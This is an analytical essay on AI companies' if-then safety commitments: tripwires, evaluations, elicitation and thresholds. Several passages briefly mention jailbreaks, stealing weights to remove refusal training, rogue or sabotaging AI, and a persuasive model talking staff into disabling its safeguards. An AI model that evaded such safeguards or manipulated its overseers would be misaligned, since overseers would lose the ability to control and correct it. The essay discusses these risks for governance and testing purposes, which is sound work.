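# If-then commitments for AI: deciding in advance which capabilities require which safeguards, and when to pause

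## What an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule about AI models that do not exist yet. It has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and we will delay if they are not". A company can adopt one voluntarily, or a government can impose one by law. Holden Karnofsky set out the framework in a September 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper. In his example, if an AI model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks for governments, gives much the same definition and example.

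The promise is conditional because developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. At the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous power that nobody designed, such as a rocket boost. A carmaker would then have to check each new car model, and would want to decide beforehand what to do about anything it found.

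A complete commitment has five parts. The tripwire is the capability named in the "if" part; companies also call it a capability threshold, a Critical Capability Level, or a High or Critical level. The test, or capability evaluation, checks whether a model can do the dangerous task or a substitute task. Because a substitute task never matches the real one exactly, a careful developer leaves a safety buffer, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the dangerous capability itself. The safeguards are the "then" part. They are mainly limits on what users can obtain from the model and security against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its restrictions.

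The fourth part is the pause clause, which requires the developer to stop development or deployment while the required safeguards are missing. Some commitments also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer set the promise aside, usually if a rival is going ahead without comparable safeguards. The last part is an enforcement mechanism, such as a board, an auditor or a regulator, that gives outsiders reason to think the developer ran the tests properly and kept its word.

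A tripwire describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability thresholds as rules that allow a risky activity only if the model is below the threshold or adequate safety measures are in place. A developer can use the two kinds of limit together by starting from a level of harm it will not accept and working back to the capability that would produce it.

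Companies publish their commitments in documents with various names, all covered by the term "safety framework". Most of these companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train, or aim to train, the most capable general-purpose models. Not every framework contains the full promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development, but only seven contained both.

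Karnofsky restricts if-then commitments to harms that somebody can feasibly prevent and that come as a small number of discrete catastrophes. For damage that builds up over many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch and react.

### Karnofsky's worked example

Karnofsky wrote his main example from scratch so that no company's commercial or legal worries would shape it. The risk in the example is an AI model that could replace a human expert as an adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still also want to use it for mass killing. Such a model would provide the expertise to anyone who had the intention. He admits that experts dispute how much of an obstacle the lack of expertise is, and that tight control of materials (DNA synthesis, for example) might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with good advice.

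The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky writes in his notes that the actor likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise or experience, and that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent.

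These details determine how capable a model must be to trigger the commitment. A weaker model would trigger it if the imagined actor had more money, or if the 10 percent were lowered to 2. Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) uses a far lower threshold of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two death tolls differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, so two developers could adopt Karnofsky's exact sentence and still be making very different commitments.

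Once a model has the capability, the commitment requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined actor from getting such advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Each safeguard is of little use without the other. The first has to be reliable because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusals. If the weights were stolen, even a model that no one could jailbreak would offer little protection, because the thief could undo the refusal training.

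If the developer cannot put these safeguards in place, it should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. The ban on storage means such a developer has to stop training before the model crosses the tripwire, because a trained model is a set of stored weights and keeping it undeployed would still break the rule. Karnofsky accepts this, and expects the rule to mean a pause in development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

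Karnofsky's version has no separate provision for a developer that overshoots and finds that it already has such a model. METR had covered this case in its founding post on the subject, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The developer would secure the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. A commitment probably needs a provision for this case as well, because developers test at intervals and capability can jump between tests.

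Karnofsky's example requires security against terrorists, although he elsewhere describes resistance to foreign intelligence services as a major goal of if-then commitments. Its storage rule, as written, also excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Yet he treats it as an open question whether such a commitment makes sense for those models, because open release has large benefits. He also assumes, without trying to show it, that the benefits of some version of this commitment outweigh its drawbacks.

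### Where the idea came from

The framework is older than Karnofsky's paper. ARC Evals (renamed METR in December 2023) developed it earlier that year as the "responsible scaling policy", and Paul Christiano contributed many of the ideas. Karnofsky also helped, so his paper is an advocate's account. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, crediting Christiano and ARC Evals, and ARC Evals posted its general description a week later. That description already included an escape clause, and its five components (limits, evaluation, protections, response and accountability) correspond closely to the five parts above.

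Anthropic built its policy around "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The company placed its models at level 2, which covered early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet useful in practice. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic had to have security measures ready before training a level 3 model, and measures against misuse ready before deploying one. It would pause if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

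OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigations, and would continue developing only those at high or below. Google DeepMind released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It listed Critical Capability Levels and possible mitigations but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations to apply, so it was not strictly a complete if-then commitment. In the same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write broadly similar frameworks.

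Karnofsky is often credited with the phrase "if-then commitments", but his acknowledgements attribute it to another paper. That paper is most likely *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Karnofsky's contribution was to explain the framework fully in public, independently of any one company's policy.

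### What the commitments were meant to achieve

Karnofsky claims two main benefits. The first is that voluntary commitments serve as a prototype for regulation. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test for these capabilities well, or how to judge whether safeguards were sufficient, and a company can try an approach and fix what doesn't work much faster than a legislature can. His example timeline had one to two years of voluntary commitments, then formal industry standards and outside audits, and regulation "imaginably as soon as two or so years" from September 2024. METR had hoped for the same progression, and expected people who had run these policies inside companies to be valuable to whoever wrote the rules.

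The second benefit is a schedule. A developer that expects its models to reach a tripwire in a certain number of years, and has promised to have jailbreak-resistant restrictions and strong security by then, can work backwards to the staff and research it needs now. Without the promise it has only a general intention to be careful, which does not determine which protection to build first. When Anthropic announced its policy, it argued that if every frontier developer had to solve a safety problem before building its next model, competition to be first would push them to solve safety problems, which it called a "race to the top".

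METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It clarified the paragraph saying so in October 2023, after readers worried that people would take it to mean the opposite. Karnofsky likewise thought that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

There is some evidence of both benefits, though much of it comes from an interested party. Announcing a substantial revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the old one had pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous content in a model's inputs and outputs. As evidence of influence on regulation, the company pointed to laws in California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice, which now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Publishing a framework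 is much less demanding than pausing, so the prototype has influenced regulation, but only the lighter parts of its design have carried over.

### Agreeing on the commitment while disagreeing about the danger

If-then commitments are politically attractive because people can supposedly accept them without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects the weapons-adviser capability next year expects the commitment to require serious safeguards then, while someone who expects it in thirty years, or never, expects the commitment to require little beyond some testing. METR made this pitch in 2023 both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The argument is logically sound, since two people can agree to cancel a picnic if it rains even when they disagree about the forecast.

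However, METR attached the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and I think most of the argument depends on it.

Developers can't observe a capability directly, so in practice they can only commit to applying safeguards if a test result is above a set threshold. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Someone who thought beforehand that a new model had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous should lower that to 10 percent if the test doesn't flag it and raise it to 90 percent if it does. Someone who started at 1 percent should move to about 0.1 percent or about 8 percent. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive will therefore also disagree about what a test result shows, even though the if-then form was supposed to set aside their disagreement about timing.

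Even if these two people started from the same estimate, they would still disagree about how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a needless delay. One may think it a thousand times worse, and the other only ten times. If they simply weigh each error by its probability, the first will delay whenever the chance of danger is above roughly 0.1 percent, and the second only when it is above roughly 9 percent. A wide safety buffer will therefore seem sensible to the first person but needlessly restrictive of harmless models to the second. METR wanted tests that catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms, but said that nobody could be sure of building them.

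Some of the most worried people did reject the compromise. *Taking control*, a set of policy proposals on extinction risk from October 2023, rejects "responsible scaling" as insufficient and demands affirmative evidence of safety from developers. Work would then wait until the developer had shown that the model was safe, whereas under an if-then commitment it continues until a test gives cause for concern. The two approaches differ less at the upper end, since Anthropic had written in 2023 that its higher levels might also require affirmative evidence of safety, which it considered generally impossible to provide at the time. But Karnofsky more or less concedes the objection. He doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out completely that a given model has a tripwire capability, and he thinks the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for some people who believe the risks are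 huge and imminent. He also acknowledges that some people think weighing costs and benefits ahead of time will never be useful.

Later experience suggests that the trouble is practical as well as philosophical. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to itself as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had only a weak argument for asking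 anyone else to do the same.

If a commitment names only X and Y, whoever reads the test results must decide what to do when the tests can neither establish the capability nor rule it out. Its drafters need to add a sentence covering that case, and that sentence is the one the two camps are least likely to agree on.

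## Choosing the tripwire capabilities

The companies that wrote the first tripwires did not publicly explain how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the reasoning. He talked to staff at the companies, to the US and UK AI safety institutes and to specialists in the relevant fields. He and his collaborators then made rough estimates of the damage each threat could do with and without safeguards, and he settled on five criteria and six capabilities that plausibly meet them. No one had yet published a detailed report of such estimates, so readers have to take much of this on trust. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake, through the marriage, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

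### Karnofsky's five criteria

First, a tripwire capability must pose a plausible threat. Karnofsky asks whether society would face a new risk if a developer widely released a model with that capability and no special safeguards. A model that only repeats what people can already find through search engines adds no new risk, even if its answers look alarming. The risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as controls on weapons materials.

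A tripwire capability must also require safeguards that are hard to build. If a quick, easy fix exists, the developer should apply it as soon as the risk looks at all likely, without needing an if-then commitment. Karnofsky's examples of hard safeguards are restrictions that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat, security that keeps determined thieves from stealing the weights, and good grounds for believing that a model isn't pursuing dangerous aims of its own (rogue AI). All of these take years of preparation, and he doubts that anyone can say when the last will be possible.

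The potential damage without those safeguards must be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He doesn't give numbers for "nontrivial" and "substantial", so a drafter who adopts the criterion has to choose them. If they mean 1 percent and 10 percent, the expected loss is at least $1 billion in both cases.

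Fraud is his example of a capability that fails the damage criterion. A model that could run convincing frauds at scale would pose a threat, but he expects the early cases to push banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same kind of AI, which would remove much of the opportunity before the losses became very large.

This is a prediction about banks, and it may not hold for every harm that arrives in small pieces. If a model helped fraudsters take $500 each from 20 million people, the loss would reach Karnofsky's lower figure of $10 billion, though no single event would be a catastrophe. Because his figures apply to catastrophes, a harm of this kind can fail the criterion at any size. His advice for such harms is to watch and react, which works when the victims notice and somebody has the money and the motive to respond. Banks have both, but voters gradually misled by a model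 may never find out. Guarding against such harms requires a limit on total losses, which is a risk threshold and not a tripwire.

The description of the capability must also be precise enough to test. Karnofsky wants it to guide the design of a limit eval, the hardest practical test of the tripwire. OpenAI's 2023 wording, "meaningfully improved assistance", is too vague for this, because two competent testers could disagree about how much improvement is meaningful, which leaves the developer to decide. Karnofsky's own weapons tripwire is easier to test because it specifies who is receiving the advice, what they already know, what they are trying to make and how likely they must be to succeed. A tester could recruit such people and give them a harmless task of similar difficulty.

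Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky uses rules of thumb to judge this and doesn't claim to forecast it. He mostly considers things that some human experts can already do, and asks what would happen if every user had a copy of such an expert. He pictures the model as a remote worker, who can write code and hold conversations but can't spy in person. He also leaves out a capability if another is likely to arrive earlier and serve as a warning. For instance, automated research in robotics or surveillance could be dangerous, but he expects automated AI research to come first.

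These rules keep the list short, but they also bias it towards dangers that people already understand, and the worst risk may be one that nobody thought to list. Karnofsky partly addresses this by including AI research. One of his reasons is that very fast progress could bring many dangers at once, including ones that are hard to predict. He also suggests that somebody might later write tripwires for general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight.

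Anthropic's experience suggests that a list can also include capabilities that don't need the safeguards attached to them. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 it reduced this tripwire to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but doesn't automatically require them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided that the capability, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for the stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it promised to reconsider its whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. OpenAI had made a similar promise in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023, committing to keep searching for "unknown-unknowns".

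### Weighing the damage against the cost of safeguards

In principle, Karnofsky's damage criterion is a cost-benefit test. The safeguards should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their expense and any delay or restriction of the model's beneficial uses. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the test would work.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to make and release a weapon capable of mass killing, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. Now suppose a model without safeguards raises each group's chance to 10 percent, the bottom of the range Karnofsky suggests for a "substantial chance". The expected number becomes 20 × 0.1 = 2 a year, an increase of 1.98.

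If each attack does $10 billion of damage, the model adds $19.8 billion a year in expected damage. Suppose filters and better security prevent 90 percent of the extra attacks and cost $1 billion a year, including the value of legitimate questions the filters wrongly block. They would avert about $17.8 billion of damage a year and easily pass the test.

A six-month pause is harder to justify. It would prevent at most 0.99 expected attacks, avoiding up to $9.9 billion in damage. If waiting cost the public $50 billion in lost benefits, the pause would fail the test, though it would pass if each attack did $100 billion in damage. The same tripwire can therefore justify one safeguard and not another.

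The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If a group instead makes an attempt only once every five years, and the model raises its chance of success only to 1 percent, the model adds 0.2 × 0.009 = 0.0018 expected attacks a year. The $1 billion filters are then worth having only if an attack would do more than about $600 billion of damage. Karnofsky's comparison for a biological attack is Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output, so the filters would be worth having even with these low guesses, though not for a threat whose worst case is $10 billion of damage.

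A developer who isn't sure that the model has the capability should also multiply the benefit by the probability that it does. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model in 2026 gives some idea of the burden to weigh against that benefit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead at about 20 percent.

### The six candidates

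Karnofsky proposes the following tripwires:

1. Basic chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, as in his worked example.
2. Advanced chemical and biological weapons: raising several moderately resourced state programmes to at least the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023.
3. Cyber operations: bringing a moderately resourced state's remote hacking up to the standard of the best intelligence services.
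4. Vulnerability discovery: dramatically speeding up the discovery of new, high-value software flaws, or of ways to exploit them.
5. Persuasion: dramatically increasing the number of people whose views or actions a professional campaign can change per dollar spent.
6. AI research and development (R&D): doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or by any means dramatically accelerating AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

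The two weapons tripwires meet the criteria most clearly. They differ mainly in who would misuse the model, and so in how strong the safeguards must be. To keep hostile states from using a model that can help develop advanced weapons, a developer would need restrictions and security that can withstand a state's attempts to jailbreak the model or steal its weights.

Karnofsky concedes that the case for the cyber tripwires is probably weaker when judged by damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, barely reaching his lower figure, and annual damage from major attacks appeared to be falling. A model that finds software flaws can also help defenders fix them. But nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on espionage. When hackers breached the US Office of Personnel Management, the most important damage was arguably to American covert operations in China. A state could also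 use a capable hacking model to steal the next model's weights. Estimates based on past attacks would not include that harm.

Persuasion meets the testing criterion well, because researchers have already measured what it costs to change a vote by television advertising or canvassing, and a tester can compare an AI campaign with those figures. The harm is much harder to measure. Restricting the model might not even help, since the main users of AI persuasion would then be people willing to break the rules or steal the weights. Karnofsky thinks that in some cases the best safeguard might be to let everyone use the model. This fits badly with a framework whose safeguards are mostly restrictions, and a drafter could write little more in advance than a commitment to "review the model's effects on persuasion."

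Of the six tripwire capabilities, AI research has the most speculative harms and requires the most demanding safeguards. Karnofsky estimates that the top research teams each have no more than a few hundred people, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. Progress might then become too fast for anyone to prepare for the next dangerous capability, and a company or country a few months ahead might gain a very large lead. He calls the worst of these scenarios "highly debatable". The tripwire is on the list because the stakes are extreme if the scenarios are right, and because it would be too late to start building safeguards once progress had accelerated.

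### Which tripwires the companies adopted

OpenAI published its own selection criteria when it revised its framework in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The first three criteria closely match Karnofsky's. OpenAI does not require, as he does, that the safeguards be hard to build, and its requirement of immediate or irreversible harm excludes slow harms more explicitly than his criteria do.

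The next table gives the key wording of tripwires from three companies. Karnofsky quotes the weapons wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind from early versions that the companies have since revised.

| Company and date | Tripwire | Operative wording | Karnofsky's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Basic weapons |
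| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Advanced weapons |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "sabotage leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D | "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams | AI R&D |
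| OpenAI, 2023 | Weapons, High | "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | Basic weapons |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (plain-language summary) | Cybersecurity, Critical | finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" | Vulnerability discovery |
| OpenAI, 2023 (dropped 2025) | Persuasion, Critical | "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" | Persuasion |
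| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | Basic weapons |

All three companies have tripwires for weapons and for AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind also covers cyber attacks.

Anthropic has no cyber tripwire. Its policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which may explain the omission, though the company doesn't say so. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any area, and *Path to Astra* treats the finding as a reason to require stronger safeguards. The same finding about an Anthropic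 model would not, by itself, cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cybersecurity reached OpenAI's highest level first even though its potential damage makes a weaker case for a tripwire than that of some other capabilities, which suggests that drafters should give a good deal of weight to how soon a capability may arrive.

The meaning of Anthropic's tripwire for novel weapons depends heavily on its definitions. Anthropic defines the team misusing the model as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model replaces expertise held by a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Anthropic compares the team's chances of success with what they would be if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. Without this fixed baseline, the threshold would drift upwards, because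 each new model would look like a small improvement on the one before it.

The company has had more trouble defining automated R&D, and revised its definition in April and July 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally improve AI systems by a factor of nine in a year, the systems would have to improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in that time. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

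The July revision also considered the case where AI systems doing research only keep AI progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the steady trend might continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Even a definition this detailed leaves room for argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report, just under the required doubling. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It could do so before measuring the required acceleration because the definition includes the words "observe or expect".

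### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, but the company removed it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under the headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

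OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. It was probably thinking of influence that builds up over many conversations and that people can later notice and correct. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI, and points to the company's own 2023 definition of the Critical level.

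He has a point, because that definition describes something much more dangerous than cheaper political advertising. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act might persuade an employee to disable its safeguards, a risk Karnofsky also raises. The harm could be immediate and irreversible. OpenAI reasonably removed the milder levels of persuasion from a framework about catastrophes, but it could have kept the Critical level.

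OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's voluntary commitment, the Preparedness Framework, still leaves manipulation out, although OpenAI (2026) says it remains the foundation of the company's approach. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a harmful manipulation level to its voluntary framework in September 2025.

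### Limits on risk and on computing power

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that, before writing a tripwire, a developer should decide how much harm it is willing to accept, as other dangerous industries do. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

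A risk threshold of this kind makes the value judgement explicit and lets a developer compare a weapons risk with a cyber risk on the same scale. Setting the number in advance also makes it harder for the developer to persuade itself later that whatever risk it is running is acceptable. A risk threshold can cover harms that build up slowly, too. One of the paper's examples is a limit on how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

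Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a developer that must keep its risk below a set number has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using the risk threshold to help choose the tripwire, then relying mainly on the tripwire to decide whether to go ahead. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk.

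The invented figures from earlier show how this would work. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add at most 0.1 expected catastrophic attacks a year. With 20 attempts a year, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.1 ÷ 20, or half a percentage point. Added to the baseline of about 0.1 percent, that puts the tripwire at a success rate of about 0.6 percent, far below the 10 percent that Karnofsky suggests. With only two attempts a year, it would be about 5.1 percent. Drafters have to guess the number of attempts, and those who write only "a substantial chance" make the same guess without stating it.

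Computing power is much easier to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has stricter duties. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so a regulator can identify the model early. A compute threshold also helps a little with unforeseen dangers, because it lets regulators single out a large model for scrutiny even if nobody has thought of what might be wrong with it.

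But training compute is a poor guide to danger. A large model may be harmless, and a developer can make an existing model more capable without training a new one. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements made after training. Koessler and her co-authors would use compute only as a first filter, to find the models to examine more closely, and then use the tripwires to determine which of those need stronger safeguards.

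## Testing whether a model is near a tripwire

Developers can choose which models to examine based on computing power, but they have to test those models to learn what they can do. For the worst dangers, the most informative test would require making the weapon, so nobody can run it. Developers have to use substitute tests, and anyone interpreting the results has to allow for how those tests differ from actually making the weapon.

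### From the ideal experiment to the question set

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper starts by describing an experiment that nobody should carry out. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. The recruits would get some time and money, basic equipment, internet access and the AI model, while a control group would get everything except the model.

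This experiment would measure both how often people with the model succeed and how much better they do than people without it. If 12 percent succeed with the model and 11 percent without it, the weapon is alarmingly easy to make, but the model contributes little. If the model raises the success rate from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent, success becomes ten times more likely but remains far below the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example tripwire.

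The closest practical test is a laboratory trial on a harmless stand-in task that resembles the hardest parts of the real one. Unlike a written test, it shows whether novices can carry out a model's advice in practice. But it leaves out some of the real task, such as obtaining materials or releasing the weapon, so people who succeed in the trial might still fail at the whole task. A low success rate offers some reassurance, but only about people with similar skill, time and motivation. These trials are also slow and expensive.

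Researchers can run a similar trial with a human expert playing the part of a future model. One group of novices can message the expert on Slack and the other can't. This tests the tripwire's assumption that remote expert advice is enough for a novice to succeed, though it doesn't measure what any existing model can do. If novices fail even with the expert's help, a model as good as the expert probably won't help them succeed either. If they succeed, the transcripts show where the advice mattered, and researchers can turn those exchanges into quick tests for models. For example, they could show a model a participant's photo of work in progress and ask what has gone wrong. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that some experiments of this kind were under way, but that the details were not public.

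Question sets are the cheapest tests, and simple tests of this kind were the most common when Karnofsky wrote. Some developers also run trials with human participants. In 2024, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models by having one group answer harmful biology questions using a model with its safeguards removed, while another group used only internet search. The group with the model saved some time and had what Anthropic believed was a minor gain in accuracy. The trial had a control group, but it measured only written answers, not whether people could carry out months of laboratory work.

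### What passing and failing show

A cheap test is useful if it checks for an ability that a dangerous model would need. A model that can't answer questions about biology can't act as an expert adviser on biological weapons, so failing the test is good evidence that the model is far from the tripwire. Passing shows only that the model meets one of many requirements.

A hypothetical example shows how such a test becomes less useful over time. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a quiz 99 percent of the time. At first, harmless models pass it only 20 percent of the time. A fail then lowers the developer's estimate from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, while a pass raises it to about 35 percent, enough to justify investigating further.

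A few years later, harmless models pass the same quiz 95 percent of the time. A pass now raises the estimate only from 10 percent to 10.4 percent. A fail would still lower it to about 2 percent, but fewer than one model in twenty will fail.

Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that easy tests were adequate for the models of the time, which did badly on them, but he expected the tests to provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger as models improved.

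### Eliciting a model's full ability

Failing a test is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability to do the task. It might instead have refused to answer, or the testers might have written poor prompts or given it too few tools. An attacker with a jailbreak or stolen weights could get round all of these obstacles. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can from the model. They use versions without refusal training, fine-tune them (train them further on a narrow set of examples), and add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task in steps.

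In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test a "worst known case" version of each model, tuned for the misuse being tested. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a model as level 3 if it could reach the dangerous capability after extra training that cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1 percent threshold with a requirement to match the efforts of realistic attackers, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

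Elicitation can fail without anyone noticing. The largest Claude 3 model scored worse than its predecessor on some experimental tests of biological design, which Anthropic took as a hint that it had not elicited the newer model's full capabilities.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the tests are scored. In Anthropic's 2023 tests of autonomy, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company thought somebody could easily improve on a 10 percent success rate. A model crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five examples listed in the policy.

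A model that succeeds on exactly 10 percent of its tries at every task has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing any one task within ten tries. If the tasks are independent, its chance of passing at least three out of five is about 77 percent, so the tests would miss nearly a quarter of such models, which the rule was meant to catch. With thirty tries at each task, they would miss fewer than one in a thousand. A commitment therefore needs to specify the number of tries as well as the tasks.

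Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. A model may pass a test because it memorised similar problems during training, and then be of little use on a new one. To prevent this, test designers try to keep their questions and answers off the public web.

However hard testers try, they can't prove that nobody else could get the model to do more. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on what these models can do.

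### Limit evals

To address the weakness of easy tests, Karnofsky proposes designing the limit eval first, meaning the hardest test that someone could, in principle, run and use for a decision within a year or so.

For basic weapons, the model would have to guide an amateur through an equally difficult but safe task. For advanced weapons, it would have to help people similar to the staff of a second-tier state programme do work that normally takes top experts. Karnofsky mentions a precedent from before AI, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. For cyber operations, he suggests giving the model to people as skilled as a moderately resourced state's hackers. They would attack consenting organisations, take no sensitive information, and explain how they got in.

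A limit eval gives designers of cheaper tests a standard to meet. They have to argue that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass their test. If the argument is sound, failing the cheaper test is evidence that a model would fail the limit eval too. Without that argument, it isn't clear what failing the cheaper test means.

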